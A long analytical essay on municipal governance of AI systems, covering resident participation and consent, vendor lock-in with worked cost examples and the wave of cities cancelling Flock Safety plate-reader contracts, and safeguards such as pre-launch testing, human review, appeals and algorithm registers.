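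The Participation Council was right to expect trouble, but its refusal would have mattered even if it had been wrong. Still, an unelected group of 15 should not necessarily be able to veto how a city checks benefits that all taxpayers fund. The elected council could have given or withheld consent for the whole city, but nobody asked it until the system was built. The elected council did have some influence. Groot Wassink later explained that he would have struggled to defend a biased algorithm against criticism from other parties.

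### The legibility trap

Amsterdam took its advisers' suggestions about the design but overrode them on whether to proceed. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that this pattern is common and that official record-keeping helps cause it. An agency accounts for participation by recording it in categories set before anyone speaks, such as the number of meetings, the topics raised and the changes made. A demand not to use the system at all fits none of these categories, unlike a comment about data security, so it tends to be left out of the record. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", borrowing from Scott.

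They examined 22 documents about Detroit, Oakland and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They noted whose voices appeared in each and where, which words described residents' input and officials' decisions, and which demands appeared in community sources but not in official ones.

Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh, has used software since 2016 to score families reported for possible child abuse or neglect. An official FAQ calls community engagement "a priority" and mentions six project meetings. An evaluation lists the stakeholders as agency staff, service providers, advocates, foundations and a judge. None of the documents lists the scored families among the participants. In separate research, affected families had objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger to children, but the official documents do not mention those objections.

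In 2017, Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition without public input or the city council's approval. When the contract came up for extension in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. Councilman James Tate defended the technology, saying that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. A 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a council vote before the city could deploy new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police define.

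Documents can show what an agency chose to publish and how the wording changed over time, but not what people said in meetings without minutes or why officials decided as they did. No document mentions families at Allegheny's meetings. This is good evidence that the county did not treat them as important participants, but weaker evidence that none came.

In the Detroit case, the main source for the 2020 vote is a report by the radio station WDET, not the council's minutes, so we can't use it to establish what the official record left out. The report also includes Petty's criticism. Elected councillors heard her, disagreed and voted, which is different from losing her demand in the paperwork and does not prove that they ignored her. Still, the police had used the technology for three years by then, and it is much harder to refuse a system already in use.

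Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases to illustrate different versions of their argument, so the cases cannot show how common the trap is. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which is outside their sample, offers some support for the argument. Its entry in the Algorithm Register lists its impact assessments and the advantages the city expected, including more equal treatment. The entry was last changed in September 2025, nearly two years after the city stopped the pilot, but it mentions neither the Participation Council's demand to stop nor the pilot's results.

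Oakland did better, which Pandey and Saxena attribute to law rather than better meetings. After residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. A later ordinance requires the elected council to approve any surveillance technology before the city acquires it. The council must first consider the commission's advice, then find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. The police must justify each technology and report on it every year. Oakland's council therefore cannot act without consultation, which Allegheny County merely reported having done.

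The commission can only recommend, so the power to refuse belongs to the council. The rule also has to be enforced, and the nine commissioners are volunteers without full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had withheld documents the commissioners asked for. Oakland therefore only partly escaped the trap. The council can refuse on residents' behalf, but the commissioners who advise it depend on the police for much of their information.

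### Switching a service on, or being unable to switch it off

A resident who has no say in what her city adopts may still be able to decline it for herself. Of the systems described so far, Abu Dhabi's AutoGov comes closest to individual consent, because residents switch it on themselves. Ruba Al Hassan, a senior official there, told Rashid how she handles her car registration: "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it."

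AutoGov is attractive because a resident can forget about it, but that also weakens her consent. She agreed to certain tasks at certain prices. If the fee doubles or the agent takes on new tasks, her agreement doesn't obviously cover the change, and she may not notice it. Setting a spending limit and asking her before each new kind of task would keep her consent up to date without much bother. The app already gives residents a small power to refuse elsewhere. Stanciuc describes how, when somebody reports a broken streetlight, the department cannot close the request until that person confirms the repair.

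The same government treats medical records very differently. Its health exchange, Malaffi, lets clinics and hospitals see each other's records, and by August 2025 it held 3.5 billion of them. The Department of Health Abu Dhabi's *Policy on the Abu Dhabi Health Information Exchange* (2020) aims to make patients' participation "mandatory". Clinics must ask for consent on their standard forms, but where consent is unavailable "for any reason", such as for old records, the policy directs them to share the data anyway. It also directs them to tell patients that sharing is part of their treatment. The National's *Thousands more Abu Dhabi patients set to have medical records uploaded* reported this term when the exchange was new. VIP patients get tighter controls on who can see their records.

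Other exchanges show that this is a choice, not a technical necessity. In neighbouring Dubai, patients can use an opt-out form to hide their records on the NABIDH exchange from one facility or from all of them. In New York, Healthix's *Giving Consent* tells patients that they can deny a provider access without affecting their care.

| System | How a resident joins | What she can refuse |
|---|---|---|
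| AutoGov, Abu Dhabi | Switches it on | All of it |
| Malaffi, Abu Dhabi | By receiving care | She can ask a provider to limit sharing |
| NABIDH, Dubai | Included unless she opts out | Sharing by one facility, or by all |
| Healthix, New York | A provider asks her | That provider's access to her records |

A reasonable argument for making everyone take part is that a doctor treating an unconscious patient needs to know about her allergies. According to the Dubai form, opting out hides records even in emergencies. A government could openly decide that this benefit justifies requiring participation, as it does with restaurant inspections. But if records are shared whether or not the patient signs, a consent form adds nothing and may mislead her into thinking she had a choice.

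The exchange now also uses AI to predict illnesses such as diabetes and heart failure. For a patient, agreeing to let a new doctor see her old test results is different from agreeing to let software estimate her risk of heart failure. Rashid found it unclear whether patients can refuse the AI analysis while still letting doctors use their records for treatment.

### When an opt-out is empty

An opt-out also works only if the alternative still exists. From December 7, 2026, Dubai residents will be able to renew their residence permits in about a minute over WhatsApp, through an AI assistant called Salama, according to *Dubai residents can renew visas in one minute via WhatsApp* (Ali, 2026). Digital services had already cut visits to the city's residency centres by 70 percent, according to *تجديد الإقامة في دبي عبر «واتساب» خلال 60 ثانية* (Al Bayan, 2026). Most people will presumably be glad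 to skip the trip, but how well a city can serve everyone else depends on how many staff it keeps.

Suppose a service centre has 50 clerks who each see 20 people a day, enough for 1,000 visitors. Visits then fall by 70 percent, to 300 a day, which 15 clerks could handle. If the city keeps only 10, they see 200 people a day and the queue grows by 100 a day. After 20 working days, 2,000 people are waiting, and a new arrival waits ten working days for something the software does in a minute. Even 15 clerks may be too few, because the people who still come often have the hardest cases. If each case takes twice as long, 15 clerks can see only 150 people a day.

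In practice, the queue would stop growing as people gave up and used the software. The city would then see even fewer visits and might take this as proof that residents prefer the automated service. It could then close the centre, even though these people had switched because of the delay. Residents who like the software also unintentionally make the counter easier to cut, because each one who switches raises its cost per visitor.

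When a staffed counter is slower than the automated service, how free residents are to opt out depends on what is at stake. A ten-day delay is a nuisance for somebody who wants a parking permit, but it leaves almost no choice for a foreigner whose right to live in the country is about to expire. Even at a fast counter, if the clerk types residents' answers into the same software and reads out the result, opting out only spares them from using the screen themselves.

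### Moving away

A resident's last option is to leave. Charles Tiebout's "A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures" (1956) argues that people reveal what they want from local government by choosing where to live. A family that wants good schools moves to a town that has them and pays taxes there. If enough people do this, town governments learn what residents want without holding a vote on each service.

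Tiebout's model assumes that people can move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job. He knew these were strong assumptions, and AI administration makes all of them less realistic. Few residents know which decisions their own city has automated, and fewer know this about neighbouring cities. Choosing a home also means accepting all of a city's services together, so a family that stays for the schools is not endorsing the software that administers benefits.

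The people whom these systems affect most are also the least able to move. Somebody who depends on welfare in Amsterdam may have a subsidised home that she could not replace elsewhere, and she would have to apply for benefits again in the next city. Hume made a similar point about the peasant. Even a family that can afford to move may find that the new city has bought the same system from the same company.

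## Vendor lock-in and a city's ability to leave

A city is locked in to a vendor when a better alternative exists but switching would cost more than the city would gain. The switching cost is everything the city must spend or lose to replace a system, including data transfer, retraining, running the old and new systems in parallel, penalties and disruption. A city that renews a contract because the software is good is not locked in, but an outsider who sees only the renewal cannot tell why the city stayed.

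### The layers of lock-in

Suppose a buildings department has used one company's AI system for eight years to check drawings and issue permits, and now wants to replace it. Its records may be in a format that only the old system can read properly. A list of permits is easy to export, but the links between each permit, the approved drawing and the inspector's later notes may not survive the move. The finance office also collects fees through the system and the fire department looks up floor plans in it, so replacing it means rebuilding both connections.

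The staff know the old system's screens and shortcuts, and the examiners who could issue permits without it may have left. The contract may have three years left, with a fee for leaving early.

The department may also depend on one particular language model. Its staff have spent years adjusting their instructions and tests to that model, and another model may respond differently to the same instructions. A city that switches vendors may also still depend on the same underlying suppliers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models may all run on the same cloud provider or the same maker's chips.

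Lock-in is hardest to see in rules that now exist only in the software. Suppose the system keeps refusing extensions on corner plots, so a clerk phones the supplier and a programmer adds an exception, which neither of them records anywhere else. Five years later, nobody at the department knows whether the exception reflects the building code, a sensible workaround or a mistake. A new system without the exception would start refusing those extensions again.

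Lock-in gets worse when one company supplies several systems, and a single fault can then affect them all. The board that oversees the police in Berkeley, California, warned the department of this risk, though it accepted that surveillance equipment would probably be easier to run if it all came from one company (Berkeley PAB, 2026).

### The hold-up problem

The economist Oliver Williamson explained how a buyer who starts with many possible suppliers can become dependent on one. Before a city signs a contract, several companies may compete for it, which keeps the price down. After signing, the city spends money on training, converted records and custom connections that are useful only with the supplier it chose, and it would lose that investment by leaving. The supplier can therefore raise its price or let the service slip, and the city will put up with it as long as leaving would cost more.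 Economists call this the hold-up problem.

A careful contract helps, but no contract can cover everything. A contract signed in 2022 is unlikely to settle whether the supplier can add an AI agent to the software in 2026 and charge extra for it. The two sides have to bargain later over whatever the contract leaves open, when the city is in a weaker position.

Suppliers do not always take advantage of this, so the theory is better at showing how much a supplier could take from a city than how much it will take. A company that exploits one city may lose the next city's contract, and it may also have invested a good deal in the relationship. Economists disagree about their favourite example, in which a maker of car bodies supposedly exploited General Motors' dependence on it in the 1920s. Ronald Coase, another Nobel laureate, went back to the records and argued that this had never happened.

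### What a supplier can charge

Suppose a city pays its supplier $1.0 million a year and a rival offers an equally good system for $0.8 million a year. Switching would cost $1.2 million upfront. The city looks five years ahead and pays each year's bill at the end of the year.

Switching would save $0.2 million a year, or $1 million over the five years. Discounted at 5 percent a year, those savings are worth 0.2 × (1 − 1.05⁻⁵) / 0.05, or about $0.87 million today. That is less than the $1.2 million cost of switching, so the city stays with its current vendor.

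The supplier can also divide the switching cost by the same discount factor, 4.33, which gives about $0.28 million a year. It can charge that much more than its rival, for a total of about $1.08 million a year, before the city would save money by leaving.

| Switching cost | Years the city looks ahead | Value of the saving at $1.0m a year | What the city does | Highest price it will tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
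| $1.2m | 5 | $0.87m | Stays | $1.08m |
| $0.6m | 5 | $0.87m | Leaves | $0.94m |
| $1.2m | 10 | $1.54m | Leaves | $0.96m |
| $1.2m | 2 | $0.37m | Stays | $1.45m |

If the city can halve its switching cost, it will leave unless the supplier cuts its price to about $0.94 million. A city can therefore save money by making it easier to leave, even if it never does.

The mayor's time horizon matters just as much. A mayor who thinks only about an election in two years will tolerate a price of $1.45 million, because she would pay the whole cost of switching and her successor would get most of the benefit.

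Risk also keeps cities with their current vendors. Suppose a city has halved its switching cost to $0.6 million, but there is a 30 percent chance that the switch goes wrong and costs three times as much. The expected cost is $0.96 million, which is more than the saving from switching is worth, so the city stays.

A company that expects to charge a city more later can afford to bid low, or even give its product away, to win the first contract. This early discount can offset some or all of the later price increases, depending on how hard companies compete for that contract. Even when it offsets them fully, the discount goes to the council that signs the first contract, while a later council pays the higher prices.

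### How cities buy AI

Real cities often know much less than the city in the example, which knows what the rival supplier charges and that the two systems are equally good. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven could not build AI systems themselves, so they depended on outside suppliers.

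In a full purchase, the city publishes what it needs, companies send proposals, a committee scores them and lawyers negotiate a contract. These cities acquired much of their AI without this process. Employees could buy cheap tools with a city purchasing card, use free ones or accept donations. A city could also adopt a contract that another government had already negotiated. One city's IT director said his office had little idea what departments bought below a certain price. Another city reviewed everything, including gifts.

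Price limits of this kind made sense when cheap purchases were usually harmless. But a free transcription tool can record confidential conversations, and a department that has used it for two years may find it hard to give up. The supplier can then start charging, and the city has no negotiated contract to protect it. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities mostly get AI by these other routes, though 19 interviews are not enough to establish how often.

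Even a full purchase left some cities in a weak position. They had to sign before they could use the system, and several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. One contract limited the city to five phone calls for support. Suppliers also refused to reveal how accurate their systems were for different groups of people, or whether they would train their models on the city's data. They often reported results on their own private test data, which made it difficult for a city to compare products and calculate what it would gain by switching.

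Some suppliers added AI to products that cities were already using. One city was uncomfortable with Zoom's AI notetaker, so it stopped paying for the service. Employees elsewhere struggled to turn off AI features in office software that the whole city relied on. By contrast, an IT director whose city required an AI review before any purchase could reject a company that called its accuracy figures "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead despite their objections.

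The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, the sample leaned towards large cities, and they did not interview suppliers. Some employees also described helpful suppliers, including a drone company that disclosed where its product was inaccurate. But British officials reported similar problems the following year in *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026). It draws on interviews with 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity staff between June and August 2025, with a focus on services for children with special educational needs.

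One interviewee described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because a supplier might take a long time to act on a request. Another said that only a few specialist companies serve local authorities, and that these companies want to add their own AI to their products and charge for it. Councils also have few people who could build an alternative. About 2 percent of staff in the local public sector have a background in data or technology, compared with 6 percent across the whole public sector. Some councils have still built their own tools, and one interviewee thought that those working with universities were moving fastest.

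### Birmingham, San Diego and Chicago

Birmingham City Council, in England, shows how expensive switching can be. In April 2022 it replaced the SAP finance software it had used for more than 20 years with a system from Oracle. This was ordinary finance software, not AI. The council expected to pay about £19 million, but by early 2024 the expected cost had risen to about £131 million. It had Oracle's standard product altered to fit its own habits, and the part that matched bank payments to the accounts did not work. Staff had to sort payments by hand, and the council could not produce reliable accounts.

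In September 2023 Birmingham's council declared that it could not balance its budget. Equal-pay claims were the larger reason, but the council also cited its failed Oracle system. It then decided to install Oracle again, in the standard version. Changing suppliers would have meant a third migration. Lock-in was only part of the trouble, because the council had also managed the project badly and customised the software to fit its old ways of working. Still, Birmingham's experience gives other finance directors a good reason to accept a price rise rather than change suppliers.

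The design of San Diego's streetlight cameras made them hard to abandon. In 2016 the city agreed to a project of about $30 million with a division of General Electric to install efficient streetlights, along with some 3,200 sensors that included cameras. Officials presented the sensors as a way to study traffic and parking. Residents later learned that the police were using the footage, and in September 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras off. Local reporters found that the cameras shared a power supply with the lamps, so the city could not cut power to the cameras without also turning off the lights. General Electric had meanwhile sold the business, leaving San Diego to deal with a company it had not chosen.

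San Diego bought cameras again in 2023, about 500 of them, with licence-plate readers from Flock Safety. In November 2026 the council voted unanimously to shut off the readers, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) by DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against Flock's readers.

A contract can lock a city in even without technical dependence, as Chicago's parking meter lease shows. In December 2008 the city leased about 36,000 meters for 75 years to a company led by the bank Morgan Stanley, in return for $1.15 billion. The council approved the deal within days of seeing it. Six months later, the city's inspector general estimated that keeping the meters would have been worth about $2.1 billion to the city. The city must also compensate the company for lost income when it takes too many metered spaces out of use, for example for roadworks. By the early 2020s the investors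 had earned back what they paid, with about 60 years left on the lease.

Collecting parking fees is easy, and many companies could do it. Chicago cannot leave its contract because it signed a lease until the 2080s and spent most of the payment within a few years. The city was short of cash during the 2008 financial crisis, so it acted like the mayor in the example who looks only two years ahead.

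### Hundreds of places leave Flock

The largest recent test of whether cities can leave an AI supplier involves Flock Safety, the Atlanta company whose license plate readers San Diego shut off. Flock sells cameras that photograph passing cars and software that reads their plates. Police can search readings from their own cameras and from those of other places that share theirs, so the system becomes more useful as more places join.

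Secure Justice, an Oakland group that opposes surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone (TechSpot, 2026). In the most recent count, the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, listed 284 local governments that had cancelled contracts between January 2025 and October 22, 2026.

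These figures count different things. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes places that only suspended their cameras. The institute's list covers all makers of plate readers but leaves out suspensions and places that switched to another company. Its count is larger despite being stricter and covering a shorter period, which suggests that cancellations continued rapidly after August. The institute may also have searched more thoroughly. Its list includes the city of Newburgh, New York, twice, so the true total is probably slightly lower.

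Flock says that more than 5,000 communities use its products, which would mean that around 5 percent have left. The company also told reporters that new partnerships with cities had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026, but did not say how many it had gained. That ratio may leave out contracts that cities ended early, which the institute says account for 21 of its 30 entries for October. In December 2026 Flock cut 391 jobs, 28 percent of its staff, after growing more slowly than it had expected (ABC News, *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards*, 2026). *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that voluntary departures had already reduced Flock's staff by 18 percent in October.

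Several things set off the votes. Michigan Public (2026) reported that early in the year, residents of various cities feared the cameras were helping the federal government find people to deport. Reports then emerged of police officers misusing the system, including one in Lufkin, Texas, who faced 100 felony charges. In Los Angeles, an inspector general found that within two months the police had investigated 161 car owners because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen. The Los Angeles police announced in July that they would not renew the contract, and objected to terms that gave Flock ownership of the data, but they were still negotiating with the company in September.

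State governments added to the pressure at the end of August. Texas stopped its agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and Florida banned plate readers from state highways. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) links these decisions to further cancellations in both states. Some places cancelled for simpler reasons. Rowan County, North Carolina, wanted to spend the money on something else, and Maries County, Missouri, cancelled after Flock's representatives missed a meeting.

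The shared network helped Flock while it was growing, because a town that joined could search its neighbours' cameras. Now each place that leaves makes the system a little less valuable to those that remain. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced that the city would not renew its contract because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

### Fees and removal

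Most of these places could leave at a fairly low cost. Some of Flock's earlier agreements required cities that left before the end of the term to pay $500 for each device the company removed. At that rate, removing 150 cameras, the number El Paso voted to shut off, would cost $75,000. Other cities avoid a penalty by letting their contracts run out. Manitowoc, Wisconsin, had all its cameras deactivated in September 2026, although its contract does not expire until 2027.

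Removing Flock's cameras could take longer than winning the vote to remove them. Hughes (2026) reports in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service* that some police departments unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, sent a constable to unplug and cover three cameras, according to breached.company (2026). Elsewhere, officials put bags over the lenses.

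Cambridge, Massachusetts, deactivated and removed its 16 Flock license plate cameras in October 2025 while it decided what to do. A month later, Flock's technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge. According to the City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025), the company was following an old work order that should have been cancelled. Nothing in the statement suggests that Flock did this on purpose, but the installation persuaded the city to end its contract. Even after a council votes to stop using a system, it can still need the supplier's cooperation to carry out that decision.

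### Denver's change of supplier

In May 2025 Denver's council unanimously rejected a two-year, $666,000 extension of the city's Flock contract. The mayor, Mike Johnston, kept the cameras running anyway, and in October he extended the arrangement for five months at no charge. He did not need the council's approval, because it votes only on contracts above $500,000. This limit let the surveillance continue without a vote, even though the council had objected to the surveillance as well as the price. Purchasing cards had the same effect in the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied.

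In March 2026 Denver dropped Flock and gave its license plate reader contract to Axon, a competitor best known for police body cameras. By the usual definition, Denver was not locked in, because it changed suppliers without much difficulty. But for residents who did not want the police to track their cars, the switch only changed which company supplied the cameras. Vendor lock-in is about whether a city can replace a supplier, so a city can avoid it without ever seriously considering whether to stop using the technology.

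Other cities rejected both Flock and a competing vendor. Englewood, just south of Denver, cancelled its Flock contract and turned down a proposal to replace the cameras with Axon's. Albany, California, voted against license plate readers from Motorola three days before its Flock contract expired. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Flock Safety Hits Staff With Massive Layoffs* that voters in numerous places also rejected Flock's readers in local referendums in November 2026.

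### Why a benefits system is harder to drop

A city cannot leave a benefits system until another one works, because it has to keep delivering the benefits it is responsible for. The same is true of the systems it uses to pay staff and keep accounts. Plate readers are easier to give up, since no law requires a city to own them. A police department that covers its plate readers can go back to working as it did a few years earlier, though it may solve some crimes more slowly, which is a real loss.

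That usually means running both for a while. In the earlier example, a year of overlap would mean paying the rival $0.8 million on top of the old supplier's bill, and that $0.8 million alone is two-thirds of the assumed switching cost. A city that gives up its cameras avoids this expense.

Flock has kept plate readings for 30 days by default, and its chief executive said in 2026 that the company would reduce this to seven. A city that leaves therefore has hardly any records to transfer. A benefits office, however, needs records that go back years, because a family may appeal an old decision or the office may need to recover an overpayment. Benefits software also contains far more rules than a plate reader, which compares a number with a list. It may have hundreds of conditions that interact.

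There is also less political pressure to replace a benefits system. Almost everybody who drives passes Flock's cameras, and people on the left and the right dislike them. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) describes two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, that ended their contracts on the same day. Only some residents depend on a benefits system, and a council may be reluctant to risk their payments to get a better contract. The Flock cancellations are therefore good evidence that cities can abandon a stand-alone tool that the public dislikes, but weak evidence that a city could replace the software it uses to pay people.

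### Whether coding agents make leaving cheap

One could object that AI coding agents have made most of this out of date. They can now read unfamiliar programs, convert records and connect systems, often in hours rather than months. If software is this easy to rewrite, switching costs should fall and lock-in should mostly disappear.

Agents do reach some of the layers, as the example of the buildings department shows.

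| Layer | What a coding agent can do | What is left for the city |
|---|---|---|
| Data formats | Write and test the conversion | Get the data from the supplier and correct old errors |
| Connected software | Rebuild the connections | Get other offices to agree and test their side |
| Staff skills | Write a manual and answer questions | Give staff time to practise |
| Contract terms | Find the notice period and the penalties | Pay them or wait |
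| Dependence on one model | Adapt the instructions and rerun the tests | Decide which differences are acceptable |
| Rules only in code | List the rules in plain language | Decide which of them are lawful |

How much this helps depends on how much of the switching cost is technical work. In the earlier example, the cost has to fall from $1.2 million to below $0.87 million before the city will leave. Suppose agents cut the cost of technical work by 90 percent and other costs stay the same. The city will then leave if technical work made up more than about 31 percent of the original cost. If it made up half, switching now costs $0.66 million, which is low enough, but if it made up only a quarter, switching still costs $0.93 million.

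Agents can probably help most with the last layer in the table. A supplier will rarely hand over its code, but a city with good records can do without it. An agent could run 100,000 old applications through the new system and compare the results with the original decisions. If 1 percent differ, the city has 1,000 cases to explain. Some will be errors in the new system, and others will be mistakes that the old one had made for years or exceptions like the one for corner plots. An agent can group the cases and suggest a reason for each group, which would save weeks of work, but a person with authority has to decide what the rule should be. In Colorado's benefits system, programmers had added rules that the legislature never passed, and an agent that copied the old behaviour perfectly would have copied those unlawful rules too.

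Agents may also help the existing supplier add features and custom connections more cheaply, and a city that accepts them becomes more dependent on that supplier. Easier migration therefore mostly benefits cities that can get their data out and leave on reasonable terms, which makes exit clauses and portability laws more valuable. Chicago's parking lease, for example, would still run until the 2080s even if an agent could convert the parking records in an afternoon.

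### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a failing organisation. People can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change it (voice). The option to leave gives the organisation something to lose, but it can also make complaints less effective. Nigeria's railways gave poor service despite competition from lorries, and Hirschman concluded that the competition had made matters worse. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained most effectively, had moved their goods to the roads, and public money covered the railways' losses.

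A city's ability to leave a supplier seems mainly to strengthen its complaints. The IT director could refuse to buy from the company that withheld its accuracy figures, while employees who relied on the same office software as everyone else could not even get a feature turned off. Flock shortened its storage period, changed its terms of use to forbid stalking and promised new protections against misuse in the same year that many cities were leaving. Criticism from politicians and arrests of police officers may have influenced Flock just as much, so nobody can say how much the cancellations contributed.

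Hirschman's railway problem could still arise, because the communities most worried about surveillance have left Flock and those that remain may be less likely to demand limits. Hirschman thought a comfortable monopoly might even welcome losing its most troublesome customers. Flock is unlikely to welcome such losses while it is cutting jobs, but a supplier with a secure hold on city finance software might.

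The danger is greater for residents. In New York, a homeowner frustrated by bad city permit software can, if she has enough money, hire an expediter, a consultant who steers permit applications through the system. She then stops thinking about the software, even though she may be the sort of person who knows a council member and writes to newspapers. The people left to deal with the software have less time and influence, so the city may hear fewer complaints even as the service gets worse.

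Well-off drivers could not easily avoid plate readers by hiring a consultant, so they had the same reason to object as everyone else, which may be part of why the campaigns succeeded. Hirschman changed his mind somewhat after 1989, when people fleeing East Germany encouraged those who stayed to protest, and exit and voice reinforced each other. Something similar seems to have happened with Flock. Residents who could not avoid the cameras complained until their city left Flock, and each city that left gave residents elsewhere an example to show their own council.

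## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Residents campaigned against Flock's cameras only after cities had put them up. Safeguards are supposed to take effect before then, or at least to limit the damage. Courts and researchers have decades of experience with a few safeguards, such as hearings and human review. Others are contract clauses that hardly any city has had to rely on.

### Testing before launch

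A city can test a system by running it alongside its staff for a few months. The software processes real applications, but only the staff's decisions count. Examiners who have seen neither answer then work out the correct one for a sample of files. This step takes the most staff time, so a city will be tempted to skip it. Without it, the test measures only how often the software matches the staff's decisions, including any unlawful ones.

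The sample also has to be large. If a system makes no serious mistakes in *n* randomly chosen files, the city can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. So 300 clean files are enough to rule out a rate above 1 percent, but ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes 3,000. Small groups need their own samples. If carers make up 2 percent of applicants, 300 random files will include about six of them, and the system could get all six right and still get more than a third of all carers' cases wrong.

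Amsterdam's Smart Check is good evidence for testing under real conditions, because the reweighted model's bias against Dutch applicants appeared only in the live pilot. Too little testing left mistakes in New York's chatbot that reporters found by asking basic questions.

### Human review and Ben Green's objection

The most common safeguard is to have an official check what the software does. Ben Green, who compared smart cities with high modernism, attacked this idea in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022). He examined 41 policies. Some forbid decisions by software alone, some require that an official be free to override it, and some ask for "meaningful" review, for example with the help of explanations. His argument runs roughly as follows:

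1. These policies allow governments to use flawed algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People are mostly unable to oversee them in the way the policies assume. They accept wrong advice, reject right advice and cannot tell which is which.
3. So the policies make flawed systems look safe, and they shift responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose the software to the staff who use it.

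Much evidence supports the second step. In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people who used a risk score to predict what criminal defendants would do did worse than the score alone, and they could not judge how accurate it was. In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks at local labour offices could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Adding a person tended to help where the person was better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better, so human review meant only to improve accuracy will probably help less as models improve.

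The third step is that blame falls on the person nearest to the failed automated system. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An examiner who has to approve 100 files in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each, but her name is on every permit, so she can be blamed if a building falls down.

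The best reply to Green comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare scores. Because of a technical fault, the software had shown call screeners the wrong score for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners could also see the family's records and knew what the caller had said. Human review therefore seems to work best when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. An examiner who reads only the agent's summary of a drawing has no such information.

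Besides catching errors, officials can hear residents out and answer a court's questions. A city can reasonably keep an official involved for these purposes, but it should not then count her as a check on accuracy.

Better design may help too. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, warn that oversight can be "technically present but practically unusable" because of a bad screen layout or too little time. They would have cities specify in the tender where a person must confirm a decision, how she can suspend the system, and whom she should contact when unsure. The people who will oversee the system would then try out these arrangements before the city accepts the software. The proposal is untested. Airports have a more established method, in which scanners occasionally show guards an image of a weapon that isn't there.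 A city could likewise slip faulty files into its reviewers' queue and count how many they catch.

Green would keep people involved, but he thinks an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts a system, and then get the plan approved by the public or its representatives. This seems the right burden of proof, and planted files would be an easy way to meet part of it.

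### Appeals, and who pays while they wait

Recourse is a resident's practical ability to have a decision explained, reviewed by a person and corrected. It does little for a tenant who loses her home before the hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the leading American case on the timing of hearings, the Supreme Court ruled that New York City had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court declined to extend this requirement to federal disability benefits, which do not depend on financial need. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedure would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Automating decisions about a benefit can change the risk of a mistake, so a procedure that was adequate for clerks may not be adequate for software.

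Suppose a benefit pays $800 a month, a hearing takes three months to arrange and 40 percent of appeals succeed, which is about the rate at which Michigan's judges changed agency decisions. For every 1,000 appeals, stopping payments until the hearing withholds $960,000 from 400 people who turn out to be entitled to it. Continuing payments gives $1.44 million to 600 people who are not entitled to it, and the city will recover only some of that. Both sums fall by two-thirds if the city hears appeals within one month. Continuing payments therefore gives the city a financial reason to hear appeals quickly, because residents would otherwise bear the whole cost of delay.

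Justice Hugo Black, who dissented in *Goldberg*, predicted that governments would respond to the ruling by investigating applicants for longer before granting them benefits. That is a real risk, so a city that continues payments during appeals should also track how long new applicants wait.

Individual appeals do little against a faulty rule that few people challenge. Appeals are much more effective when the office handling them groups them by cause and searches for everyone else the same rule has affected.

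### Public registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in September 2020. Each entry explains in plain language what a system is for, what data it uses and how people supervise it, and lists a contact. An official can write an entry in a few hours or days, so registers are among the safeguards that require the least work.

The registers' main weakness is incompleteness. Both started with only a handful of entries. In "Dutch Comfort" (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argued that cities were getting credit for openness while leaving out the most contentious uses of AI. Rotterdam's later audit supports their argument, since it found three times as many risky algorithms as the city had listed. New York's Local Law 35 makes disclosure compulsory, but older tools can still be disclosed years late.

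There is little evidence that many residents read algorithm registers. Journalists exposed Rotterdam's model and New York's chatbot by other means, though a register makes it easier to request documents about a system by showing that it exists.

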